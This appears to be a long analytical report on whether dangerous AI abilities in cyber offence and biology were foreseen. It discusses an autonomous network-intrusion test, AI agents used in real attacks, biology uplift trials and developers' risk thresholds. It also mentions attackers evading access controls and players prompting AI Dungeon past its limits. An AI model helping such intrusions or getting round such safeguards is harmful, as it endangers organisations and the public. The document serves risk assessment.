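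Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference between the models. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The rise from no successes to success on every attempt happened between consecutive generations of OpenAI's models, and it is steeper than any in AISI's earlier range results.

It is less certain that the underlying skill jumped. Success on the range is all or nothing, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have failed at one step or at nearly all of them. Success rates can also miss large differences between models. Both Astra models succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as the other.

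Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, also found a large improvement between the same two generations, using a different kind of test. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model found and exploited previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the products. Finding a large improvement on a different kind of test makes it unlikely that the Zero Energy result came from some peculiarity of the range.

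The result is still weak evidence of what a member of the public could do to a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main reasons. AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, but they would restrict a customer using the public version. No security team was watching the network, and one might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. A mistake in the set-up also gave the model an unintended foothold.

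The first of these limits protects people only while the safeguards work and the weights stay secret. The absence of defenders probably matters more, because a run that takes 15 hours gives an alert security team plenty of time to respond. But many small organisations have no such team, so an undefended network is fairly realistic for them.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, a week before AISI published that result, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks in which people used software designed for authorised security testing to direct AI agents. The attackers ran the agents on cheap open models or through access bought from illegal resellers. One of these testing tools was reportedly used in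 a break-in at the European Commission in October.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. It still credited the software with "an uplift in capability", apparently because the agents use the tools faster, search more thoroughly, learn at once from failure and cost little to run in large numbers. They can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years. The agents mostly raise the number of attempts, though they may also raise the chance of success against organisations that had previously escaped notice.

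Established good practice, such as keeping systems up to date and limiting who has administrator access, would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen, however many agents tried. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change if the makers of future tools put more effort into stealth. The known attacks may be a biased sample, since quiet AI-assisted attacks are less likely to be noticed.

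Three weeks earlier, officials had said they had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the growing number of flaws that companies were finding, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements are compatible because AI was helping engineers find many new flaws, while attackers were mostly using it on old ones.

### How well the forecasts did

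The NCSC was right about the direction of change. It said in 2024 and again in 2025 that AI would mainly strengthen existing methods, as it did in the attacks of autumn 2026. Its view that, before 2025, AI would give little help with moving through a network also fits the test results, since GPT-4o completed fewer than two of the 32 steps in The Last Ones.

It was less accurate about pace. In June 2026, it was forecasting that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Something close to this had happened by November, when attackers were using AI on known weaknesses across several sectors, though the forecasters may have had larger attacks or more critical systems in mind.

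The 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 is harder to assess. GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy in November 2026 without human help, so a model with much of the required ability existed within the forecast period. But the forecast was about actual attacks, and that autumn's attacks were automated but not advanced. Even one fully automated advanced attack would prove little, since unlikely events sometimes happen. The assessors' reasoning has held up less well than their forecast, because they thought skilled people would have to stay involved, and in Zero Energy nobody did.

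People with the best data were surprised as well. After the Zero Energy result, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had also twice overestimated the doubling time. New data cut its estimate from 8 months to 4.7, and the next models then beat the 4.7-month trend. Two errors are not many, but they gave forecasters some reason to expect a third. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

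### How severe the harm has been

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC described in November caused downtime for some organisations and gave intruders a foothold in others. This is ordinary cybercrime in larger quantities, and it is far below the threshold for catastrophe in the California and New York laws. The full harm may take time to appear, however, because an intruder with a foothold can do the damage later.

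National statistics can't yet show how much AI has added to cyberattacks, because the NCSC's figures cover the year to 31 August 2026, which ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks began. Constantin reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks that year, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Comparing these figures with earlier years is also risky, because the reviews may not count the same thing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* gives 204 nationally significant incidents for the previous review. It also reports that the agency's chief, Richard Horne, called the number "fairly steady" in April 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a fall to 80.

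Cyberattacks of all kinds, with or without AI, cost British organisations an estimated £14.7 billion a year. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone put its direct costs from an attack in 2025 at about £196 million (roughly $260 million). News reports of that attack do not mention AI, nor do reports of the attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. Britain and the EU blamed the Polish attack on Russia's security service, and it could have left 500,000 people without power if it had worked. Attackers could evidently threaten severe harm before AI agents became common. The worry about AI is that many more people may soon be able to attempt such attacks.

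NCSC officials differ in emphasis on whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. In the annual review, the agency said that defenders would keep a structural advantage, because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but only if they invest in using it. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, since automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Both could be right. Major software companies are now fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project that maintains the core of Linux fixed more than a thousand in one month, but a hospital or a small firm benefits only once it installs the fixes.

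## Was the growth of AI ability in biology foreseen, and how dangerous is it?

AI companies expected their models to become dangerously capable in biology. Two of them said so in 2025, before they had established that any model had reached that point. Models' scores on tests of laboratory knowledge have kept rising since, as the companies expected. Experts still disagree about how much this has increased the danger of a biological attack. In the largest experiment so far, novices with AI help were no more likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet.

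### Warnings in advance

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not determined that the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that under the company's rules, a model gets stricter protections if it reaches a capability threshold or if the company hasn't yet established that it is far enough below one. Anthropic had thought it might have to take this step for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It judged that model to be below the threshold but warned that the next ones might not be. The full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes how the company prepared the safeguards for models it had yet to release.

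The new safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also made it harder for outsiders to steal the model's weights.

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level in its safety framework. A model at that level could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI executives gave the same warning in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). One of them, Johannes Heidecke, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach the level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological*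 (2025).

OpenAI reasoned that the skills that make a model useful to biologists, such as interpreting data and guiding experiments, could also help someone with little expertise recreate a known biological threat. It considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It also admitted that its assessments rested on assumptions that are hard to test.

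A month later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, and treated it as having reached the High level. The company said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The forecast therefore came true in a rather weak sense. OpenAI predicted that a model would reach a level and also decided whether one had. Anyone can compare the NCSC's forecasts about cyberattacks with the attacks that followed, but there is no similar outside check on a company's decision to be careful. Neither company predicted a particular test score, but both correctly predicted that models would soon be good enough at biology that their developers could no longer confidently call them safe.

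### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known measure of this ability is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Researchers from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, published it in 2025 with colleagues from the Center for AI Safety and from universities in the United States and Brazil. *New Lab Partner* (Chow 2025), an article for Time, describes how they consulted virologists to write very difficult practical questions. A typical question concerns a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. According to eWeek, the test's 322 questions combined text with images and covered basic knowledge, image interpretation and tacit knowledge, which scientists usually learn at the bench and seldom write down. The researchers left out explicitly hazardous material, so the test measures skills that a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker would both need.

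Time gives these average scores:

| Who took the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Virologists with doctorates, on questions in their own areas | 22.1% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% |

The experts' low score shows how hard the questions are. A working virologist can repeat an experiment, examine the result and ask a colleague, so the scores don't show that o3 was twice as good a virologist. In June 2025 OpenAI still placed o3 below its High level, so it evidently didn't consider the score conclusive.

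Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight sets of biology questions, running each set ten times. The best score on the VCT questions that need no images more than quadrupled. At a steady rate, a fourfold rise over those 29 months would mean the score doubled about every 14 or 15 months. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the test will eventually stop distinguishing good models from better ones.

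Newer results fit the trend. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places a model called Beam among the highest scorers on the VCT's text-only questions, on which experts averaged 21.1%. The benchmark it describes has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, so the text-only set has 107. Because this set is smaller than the one used in 2025 and has no visual questions, scores on it aren't directly comparable with o3's 43.8%. Beam's developers also tested it on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. The developers caution that the VCT measures knowledge, not whether a model could help with misuse from beginning to end.

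SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* finds that scores on several biology tests have risen clearly with successive generations of models, and advises policymakers to expect the rise to continue. Some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family because their developers trained them to refuse risky questions or added filters that block such questions. A public model's low score may therefore reflect its safeguards rather than its knowledge.

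### A trial with 153 novices

Measuring uplift requires knowing what people could have done without the AI, so researchers usually run a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

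All 153 participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers divided them into two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI tools. The 77 in the other could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

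The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted for those tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
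| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The small difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the AI group did only about a fifth as well as they predicted. They overestimated how much AI would help, whereas in cyber offence, people with good data had underestimated how fast AI would improve.

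The other measures look somewhat better for AI. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants and reached it among those who attended regularly, although dropping people who left early weakens the comparison. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range for that estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

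The main result is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because only nine people completed the three tasks. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The result is stronger evidence against the large effect that forecasters expected, at least for these models and these users.

The models are also old. At the start, participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 came out two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in the final week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models, and people's skill in using them, will improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board. The study was registered in advance and judged blind, which leaves little room for the Forum's involvement to have affected the main finding.

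### Why test scores, uplift and danger come apart

On the VCT, o3 got about twice as many questions right as experts did. Hong's AI group had access to the same model but completed the central tasks no more often than people without it. This is partly because the VCT gave the model questions that virologists had written in precise technical language, with the relevant facts included. A novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, work out which details matter, describe them to the model and then judge whether the answer makes sense.

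The participants' experience fits this account. They got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but had trouble assembling DNA, for which the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Beginners would have found it hard to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though the models could interpret images.

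Hong and colleagues offer another explanation, that people more skilled at prompting would have got more out of the same models. It's hard to tell how much weight to give this. Participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped. But all of them were beginners at this work, and an experienced biologist would ask different questions.

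Hands-on skill wasn't always the barrier people had assumed. Growing cells depends heavily on technique, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. The DNA and virus work was much harder than the researchers had expected. A biosecurity expert who assumes that the need for "tacit knowledge" generally protects the public could therefore be wrong about which parts of the work it makes difficult.

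A person who gets uplift from AI still needs access to materials to cause harm. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and ingredients, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into a single project. A person planning an attack would have to arrange all of that without attracting attention. OpenAI's forecast also described physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one.

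Suppose someone has a 1% chance of obtaining the materials they need, and AI doubles their chance of then succeeding in the laboratory from 5% to 10%. Their overall chance also doubles, but only from 0.05% to 0.1%. If they have no chance of getting the materials, AI doesn't improve their overall chance, however well it scores on biology tests. Governments and companies can therefore reduce the danger without changing the model, for instance by having sellers of synthetic DNA check customers' orders.

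A tiny increase in probability may still matter a great deal, because a biological attack could kill so many people. Take ten groups a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. These numbers are invented. The expected harm is

10 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

If AI doubles each group's chance, that becomes 2,000. Yet the probability of a decade without any such attack falls only from about 99% to 98%, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence about whether AI had doubled the risk. Biosecurity officials have to rely on indirect evidence, whereas cybersecurity officials can count incidents every month and correct their estimates.

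Uncertainty about uplift also matters more when the possible harm is so large. If Hong's range of 0.74 to 2.62 applied to those ten groups, which is a big assumption, the effect of AI could be anywhere from 260 fewer expected deaths a year to 1,620 more, and two experts who agreed on every test score could still differ by that much.

### Anthropic's judgements in late 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

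Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had passed CB-1. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed, as it had earlier models, and applied the corresponding safeguards. More than a year after releasing Claude Opus 4, the company was still acting out of precaution, although its models had become considerably more capable.

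Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the CB-2 threshold. Experts in biological defence used the model to develop attack scenarios and rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading specialist could give). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Nobody has yet given a model a 4. Two of the chemists rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, so the result can depend a lot on who is on the panel.

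Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten, figures that proved to be guesses, and plans that were too optimistic until someone challenged them. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Hong's novices had much the same problem. This suggests that current models may help a trained biologist more than a beginner, whereas OpenAI's definition of High concerns beginners.

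Another exercise gave a more worrying result. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had specialists in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the others. With the model's help, biologists from outside the field had made up most of the difference in expertise.

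Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, also places the model at CB-1 but below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and showed no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as the public versions of its most capable models.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

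The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but doubted the method behind it. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes some of the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In an exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

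Estimates of what people could have done without AI deserve some caution. In Hong's trial, the internet-only group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while the group with AI came to think it was less helpful. A comparison group working without the model would be more informative than participants' opinions.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear how high the numbers must go before it declares the threshold crossed. Each model improves a little on the last, and one day someone may find a way around the remaining weaknesses, suddenly making models much more useful for building weapons. He wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

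This doubt seems reasonable. As in the hypothetical 32-step attack, one missing step could keep experts' ratings low until a new model or a clever user supplies it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's decision on that model depended heavily on exercises with people, which are slow and expensive to repeat. Another critique, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, argues that with an all-or-nothing threshold, any missing piece counts as evidence that a model hasn't crossed it. Intermediate warning levels would let partial evidence trigger a response.

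Nobody has shown that such a jump is coming. The assessments describe modest gains from one model to the next, and Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that this model had made the jump. He worries that usefulness could increase unexpectedly even if test scores continued to rise steadily.

### What people still dispute

Evidence from actual misuse is thin and hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that between December and August it had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Scientists also do such work to understand pandemics, so Anthropic couldn't easily determine the researchers' intentions. It did not take the cases as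 a sign that an attack with Claude's help was imminent, but it concluded that state actors of concern were pursuing significant research with possible military uses and routinely evading its access controls.

These cases don't fit the forecasts of 2025, which were mostly about lone amateurs. Trained researchers can recognise more of a model's mistakes and may already have a laboratory, so the barriers that held back Hong's novices would matter less to them. But trained researchers also need less help from AI.

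Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. The experts were most worried about less-skilled groups and states, the people for whom the trial found little benefit. They may be right about the models of 2026 or 2028, which Hong and colleagues did not test. But an earlier group of experts wrongly expected AI to help novices substantially.

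The concern extends beyond general-purpose models to AI systems trained specifically on biological data. Researchers from several universities warned in 2026 that developers often release these systems without basic safety assessments. A test of whether a chatbot can help a beginner in the laboratory provides little information about these systems, which mostly help experts.

Developers saw AI's ability in biology coming and announced it, and test scores rose as they had expected, but experts still disagree about whether the result is a slight increase in risk or a large one. People who worry about emergent abilities usually assume the opposite, that an ability's arrival is uncertain but its danger will be clear once it arrives. More test scores are unlikely to settle the disagreement about risk. Repeating Hong's trial with current models would help more, though it would need about 300 people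 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

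## Does it matter for risk whether an ability was foreseen?

Foreseeing a dangerous AI ability reduces harm if people use the warning to build defences. The best reason to think unpredictability matters, even if it is separate from danger, is that a surprise leaves no time to prepare. How much this matters depends on how harmful the ability is and how long the defences take to build. Researchers can now forecast some test scores fairly well, but they are much worse at forecasting when an ability will become dangerous, and their methods don't forecast harm at all.

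### The value of a warning

Suppose that defenders need *B* months to build protection against an ability, and that they start work *W* months before attackers begin to use it. The number of months without protection is

U = max(0, B − W)

The result never falls below zero, because finishing early doesn't undo harm from somewhere else. If the ability does *h* units of harm in each unprotected month, the total harm is h × U. In these invented cases, the defences take 12 months to build:

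| Ability | Harm per unprotected month | Months of warning used | Unprotected months | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, unforeseen | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Severe, unforeseen | 100 | 0 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Severe, foreseen | 100 | 6 | 6 | 600 |
| Severe, foreseen | 100 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Six months of warning prevents 600 units of harm from the severe ability, so the objection is right that surprise can make a danger much worse. But even when people act on that warning, the severe ability does 50 times as much harm as the minor one that took everyone by surprise. Its harm would fall below the minor ability's 12 units only if defenders were less than four days late.

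Surprise also can't make a harmless ability dangerous in this model. Three-digit addition does no harm, so the total is zero however suddenly the ability appeared. Someone who knows only that an ability was unforeseen knows that *W* was zero but nothing about *h*.

Forecasting a dangerous ability is only one way to give defenders time to prepare. They can also gain time after the ability appears, because attackers may not begin to use it until much later. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model, tells defenders and keeps the model private for six months, that gives defenders six months to prepare, even though nobody forecast the ability.

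In the model, the date of the first attacks is known, but a forecast that is right on average can still leave people exposed. Suppose defenders expect the severe ability in 12 months, but it is equally likely to arrive in 6 or in 18. It does 600 units of harm if it arrives in 6 months and none if it arrives in 18, so the average is 300. The extra six months in the later case don't make up for the missing six in the earlier one. To rule out any unprotected time, defenders would have to start six months earlier than the forecast suggests.

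Defences may also be imperfect. If they stop 90% of the harm, the severe ability still does 10 units of harm a month once they are finished, however early the warning came. Harm may also come as a single disaster rather than month by month. If each unprotected month has a 1% chance of catastrophe, the risk is about 11% over 12 such months and about 6% over six. Warning therefore still lowers the risk, but it doesn't help if the catastrophe comes before the defences are ready.

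Vague warnings are worth less than the formula suggests. An engineer who knows which program has a flaw can repair it, but one who knows only that AI will get better at finding flaws doesn't know where to look. Preparing also costs money, some of which is wasted if the ability never arrives.

### Predictable progress and unpredictable abilities

Some researchers think the predictable side of AI progress also adds to the danger. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed that developers can predict a large model's overall loss, but not its specific abilities or what people will do with them. They compared this to weather forecasting, where a season's average is easier to predict than the weather on any one day.

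Besides GPT-3's three-digit addition, another example was a jump on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that scaling laws make it less risky to invest in a larger model, because the company can count on it being better overall. Companies therefore build larger models quickly, without knowing which particular abilities they will have. The regularity of scaling laws reassures some people about AI, but it is also one reason AI advances so fast. In the warning model, this investment makes abilities arrive sooner and leaves defenders less time.

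An ability can go unnoticed even after training, because people can type anything into a language model and nobody can test every input. One company adapted GPT-3 to run a fantasy role-playing game called AI Dungeon, and players found that the right prompts could get it to discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether defendants in Florida would commit another crime. They thought nobody should use a language model for this, and chose the task to illustrate how a model could acquire a harmful use its developers had never considered.

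This is a good argument that developers will sometimes release models without understanding the consequences, but it doesn't show how bad the consequences will be. Ganguli and colleagues called the abilities in their examples of sudden jumps "relatively anodyne" and said only that harmful ones might appear in the same way.

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, also identify the combination of predictable general progress and unpredictable specific abilities as a source of risk. A forecaster could predict an ability that combines several simpler skills, as in the 32-step attack, by tracking each skill. But Anwar and colleagues think the unpredictability is hard to remove because nobody is likely to have an accurate list of the component skills for several of the abilities people care about.

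A smoother metric can reveal steady progress towards an ability that seemed to appear suddenly, but it gives warning only if somebody chooses it beforehand. Researchers who find the right metric a year after the jump show that it was predictable in principle, but too late to warn anyone. The metric must also track the ability itself, because a smooth rise in something slightly different could produce a confident forecast of the wrong thing.

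### Does slow adoption give people time?

People might have enough time to respond to an unforeseen ability if it takes years to affect the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case for this since 2025, in an essay and a newsletter both called *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that many steps separate an improvement in AI from its effects on society. Companies have to turn a model into products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change their procedures and sometimes the law. People can intervene at each step, so how fast models improve matters less than it seems. In slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan puts the timescale of AI's transformative effects at "over decades".

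In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its social effects to surprise people. They don't use "normal" to mean harmless or predictable. They prefer building resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to relying on predictions.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, replies that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to install an official AI tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their phones. The two sides disagree even about how fast adoption has been. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion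 on a diagnosis. The studies presumably asked different doctors different questions, but the gap is very wide for something people can observe directly.

The AI Futures Project also accepts that progress is continuous, but denies that this makes it safe. It points out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Much of its case depends on a further prediction that AI will start improving itself and make past rates of adoption a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better technical design could remove obstacles outside the AI system, though they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but says it does not follow that the technology is normal.

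The argument from slow adoption applies much better to jobs than to attacks. If criminals took three years to adopt a new ability, defenders who needed 12 months would be ready even after a complete surprise. But criminals don't need to retrain a workforce or consult a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan say so in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They explain that their views on misuse have always rested on whether attackers or defenders gain more from an ability, and on how much society invests in resilience, rather than on slow adoption.

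They wrote this in answer to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks that AI differs from earlier technologies because its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Here again, an argument about danger relies partly on surprise. In the warning model, surprise is a reason to look for other ways to gain time, but how much to sacrifice for that time depends on how harmful the ability could be.

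Resilience can shorten the time defenders need. Suppose a country has already separated its important networks, rehearsed recovering from backups and arranged rapid repairs, so that building the remaining defences against a new ability takes 4 months instead of 12. The severe ability would then do 400 units of harm even if nobody foresaw it. Without those preparations, it would do 600 units even if defenders had 6 months' warning and used it well. General preparation can therefore reduce harm more than a fairly good forecast, and people can start on it without knowing which ability will come next.

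Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is tools that automatically find flaws in software. These tools have been far better than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they have mostly strengthened defence, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could take major websites offline. Society survived those attacks and learned from them, but it might not be able to do the same after a biological attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend measures for biology, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

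Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting access to advanced models because openly available ones follow within months. This is a good reason to doubt that restrictions can work for long, but a delay of a few months matters a lot when the harm is severe. In the example, each month of delay that defenders use saves 100 units. They accept part of this, writing that evaluations before release could give defenders more time if governments and companies do them well.

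### Warnings that nobody uses

*W* counts only the time defenders spend preparing. If a forecaster gives two years' notice and defenders start work six months before the first attack, *W* is six months. If they start after the attack, *W* is zero, as it would be for a complete surprise.

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call the disasters that result "predictable surprises", meaning ones that leaders had enough information to anticipate but failed to prevent. American City & County's *EXTRA, EXTRA/Predicting the predictable surprise*, a notice of their 2004 book, gives the September 11 attacks and the collapse of Enron as their examples. Bazerman and Watkins blame psychological, organisational and political barriers, according to Istari's *Predictable Surprises*, a summary of their article. A hospital that has been warned about AI-assisted attacks could face all three. Its managers may discount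 a threat that has never affected them, the security team may know about the danger while another department controls the budget, and patients' groups may want the money spent on nurses.

People choose cases like Enron after the disaster, when the relevant warning stands out from all the others. Leaders also receive many warnings that turn out to be false alarms, and some that they act on in time to prevent a disaster. These cases therefore can't show how often leaders ignore good warnings, but they do show that a foreseeable disaster can still happen, so a predictable ability isn't necessarily safe.

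The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 partly fit the description. The affected organisations had more than two years of warning from the NCSC, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Other organisations may well have heeded the warning and escaped harm, which would have left no incident to report.

Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence also depends on people using the time they have. In his slides, Narayanan wrote of preparation for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." But by 2026 the two called governments' investment in resilience underwhelming. They noted that the American federal government had yet to take concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as requiring AI companies to be more transparent. They say resilience needs many agencies and organisations to cooperate, and they attribute the slow progress to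 a general weakness in policymaking, which better forecasts would not fix.

### How good forecasts are now

For test scores, forecasts have become quite good under favourable conditions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how well a model could do on a test given the computing power that went into its pre-training. They used thousands of openly available models, many of which people had improved after pre-training in different ways. Instead of fitting the average score, they fitted a line that 98% of models should fall below, which they call a capability boundary. If *z* is the logarithm of the computing power, the boundary is

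q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

This is an S-shaped curve that starts near y₀ and levels off near y₀ + L. The constants *a* and *b* set where it rises and how steeply. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

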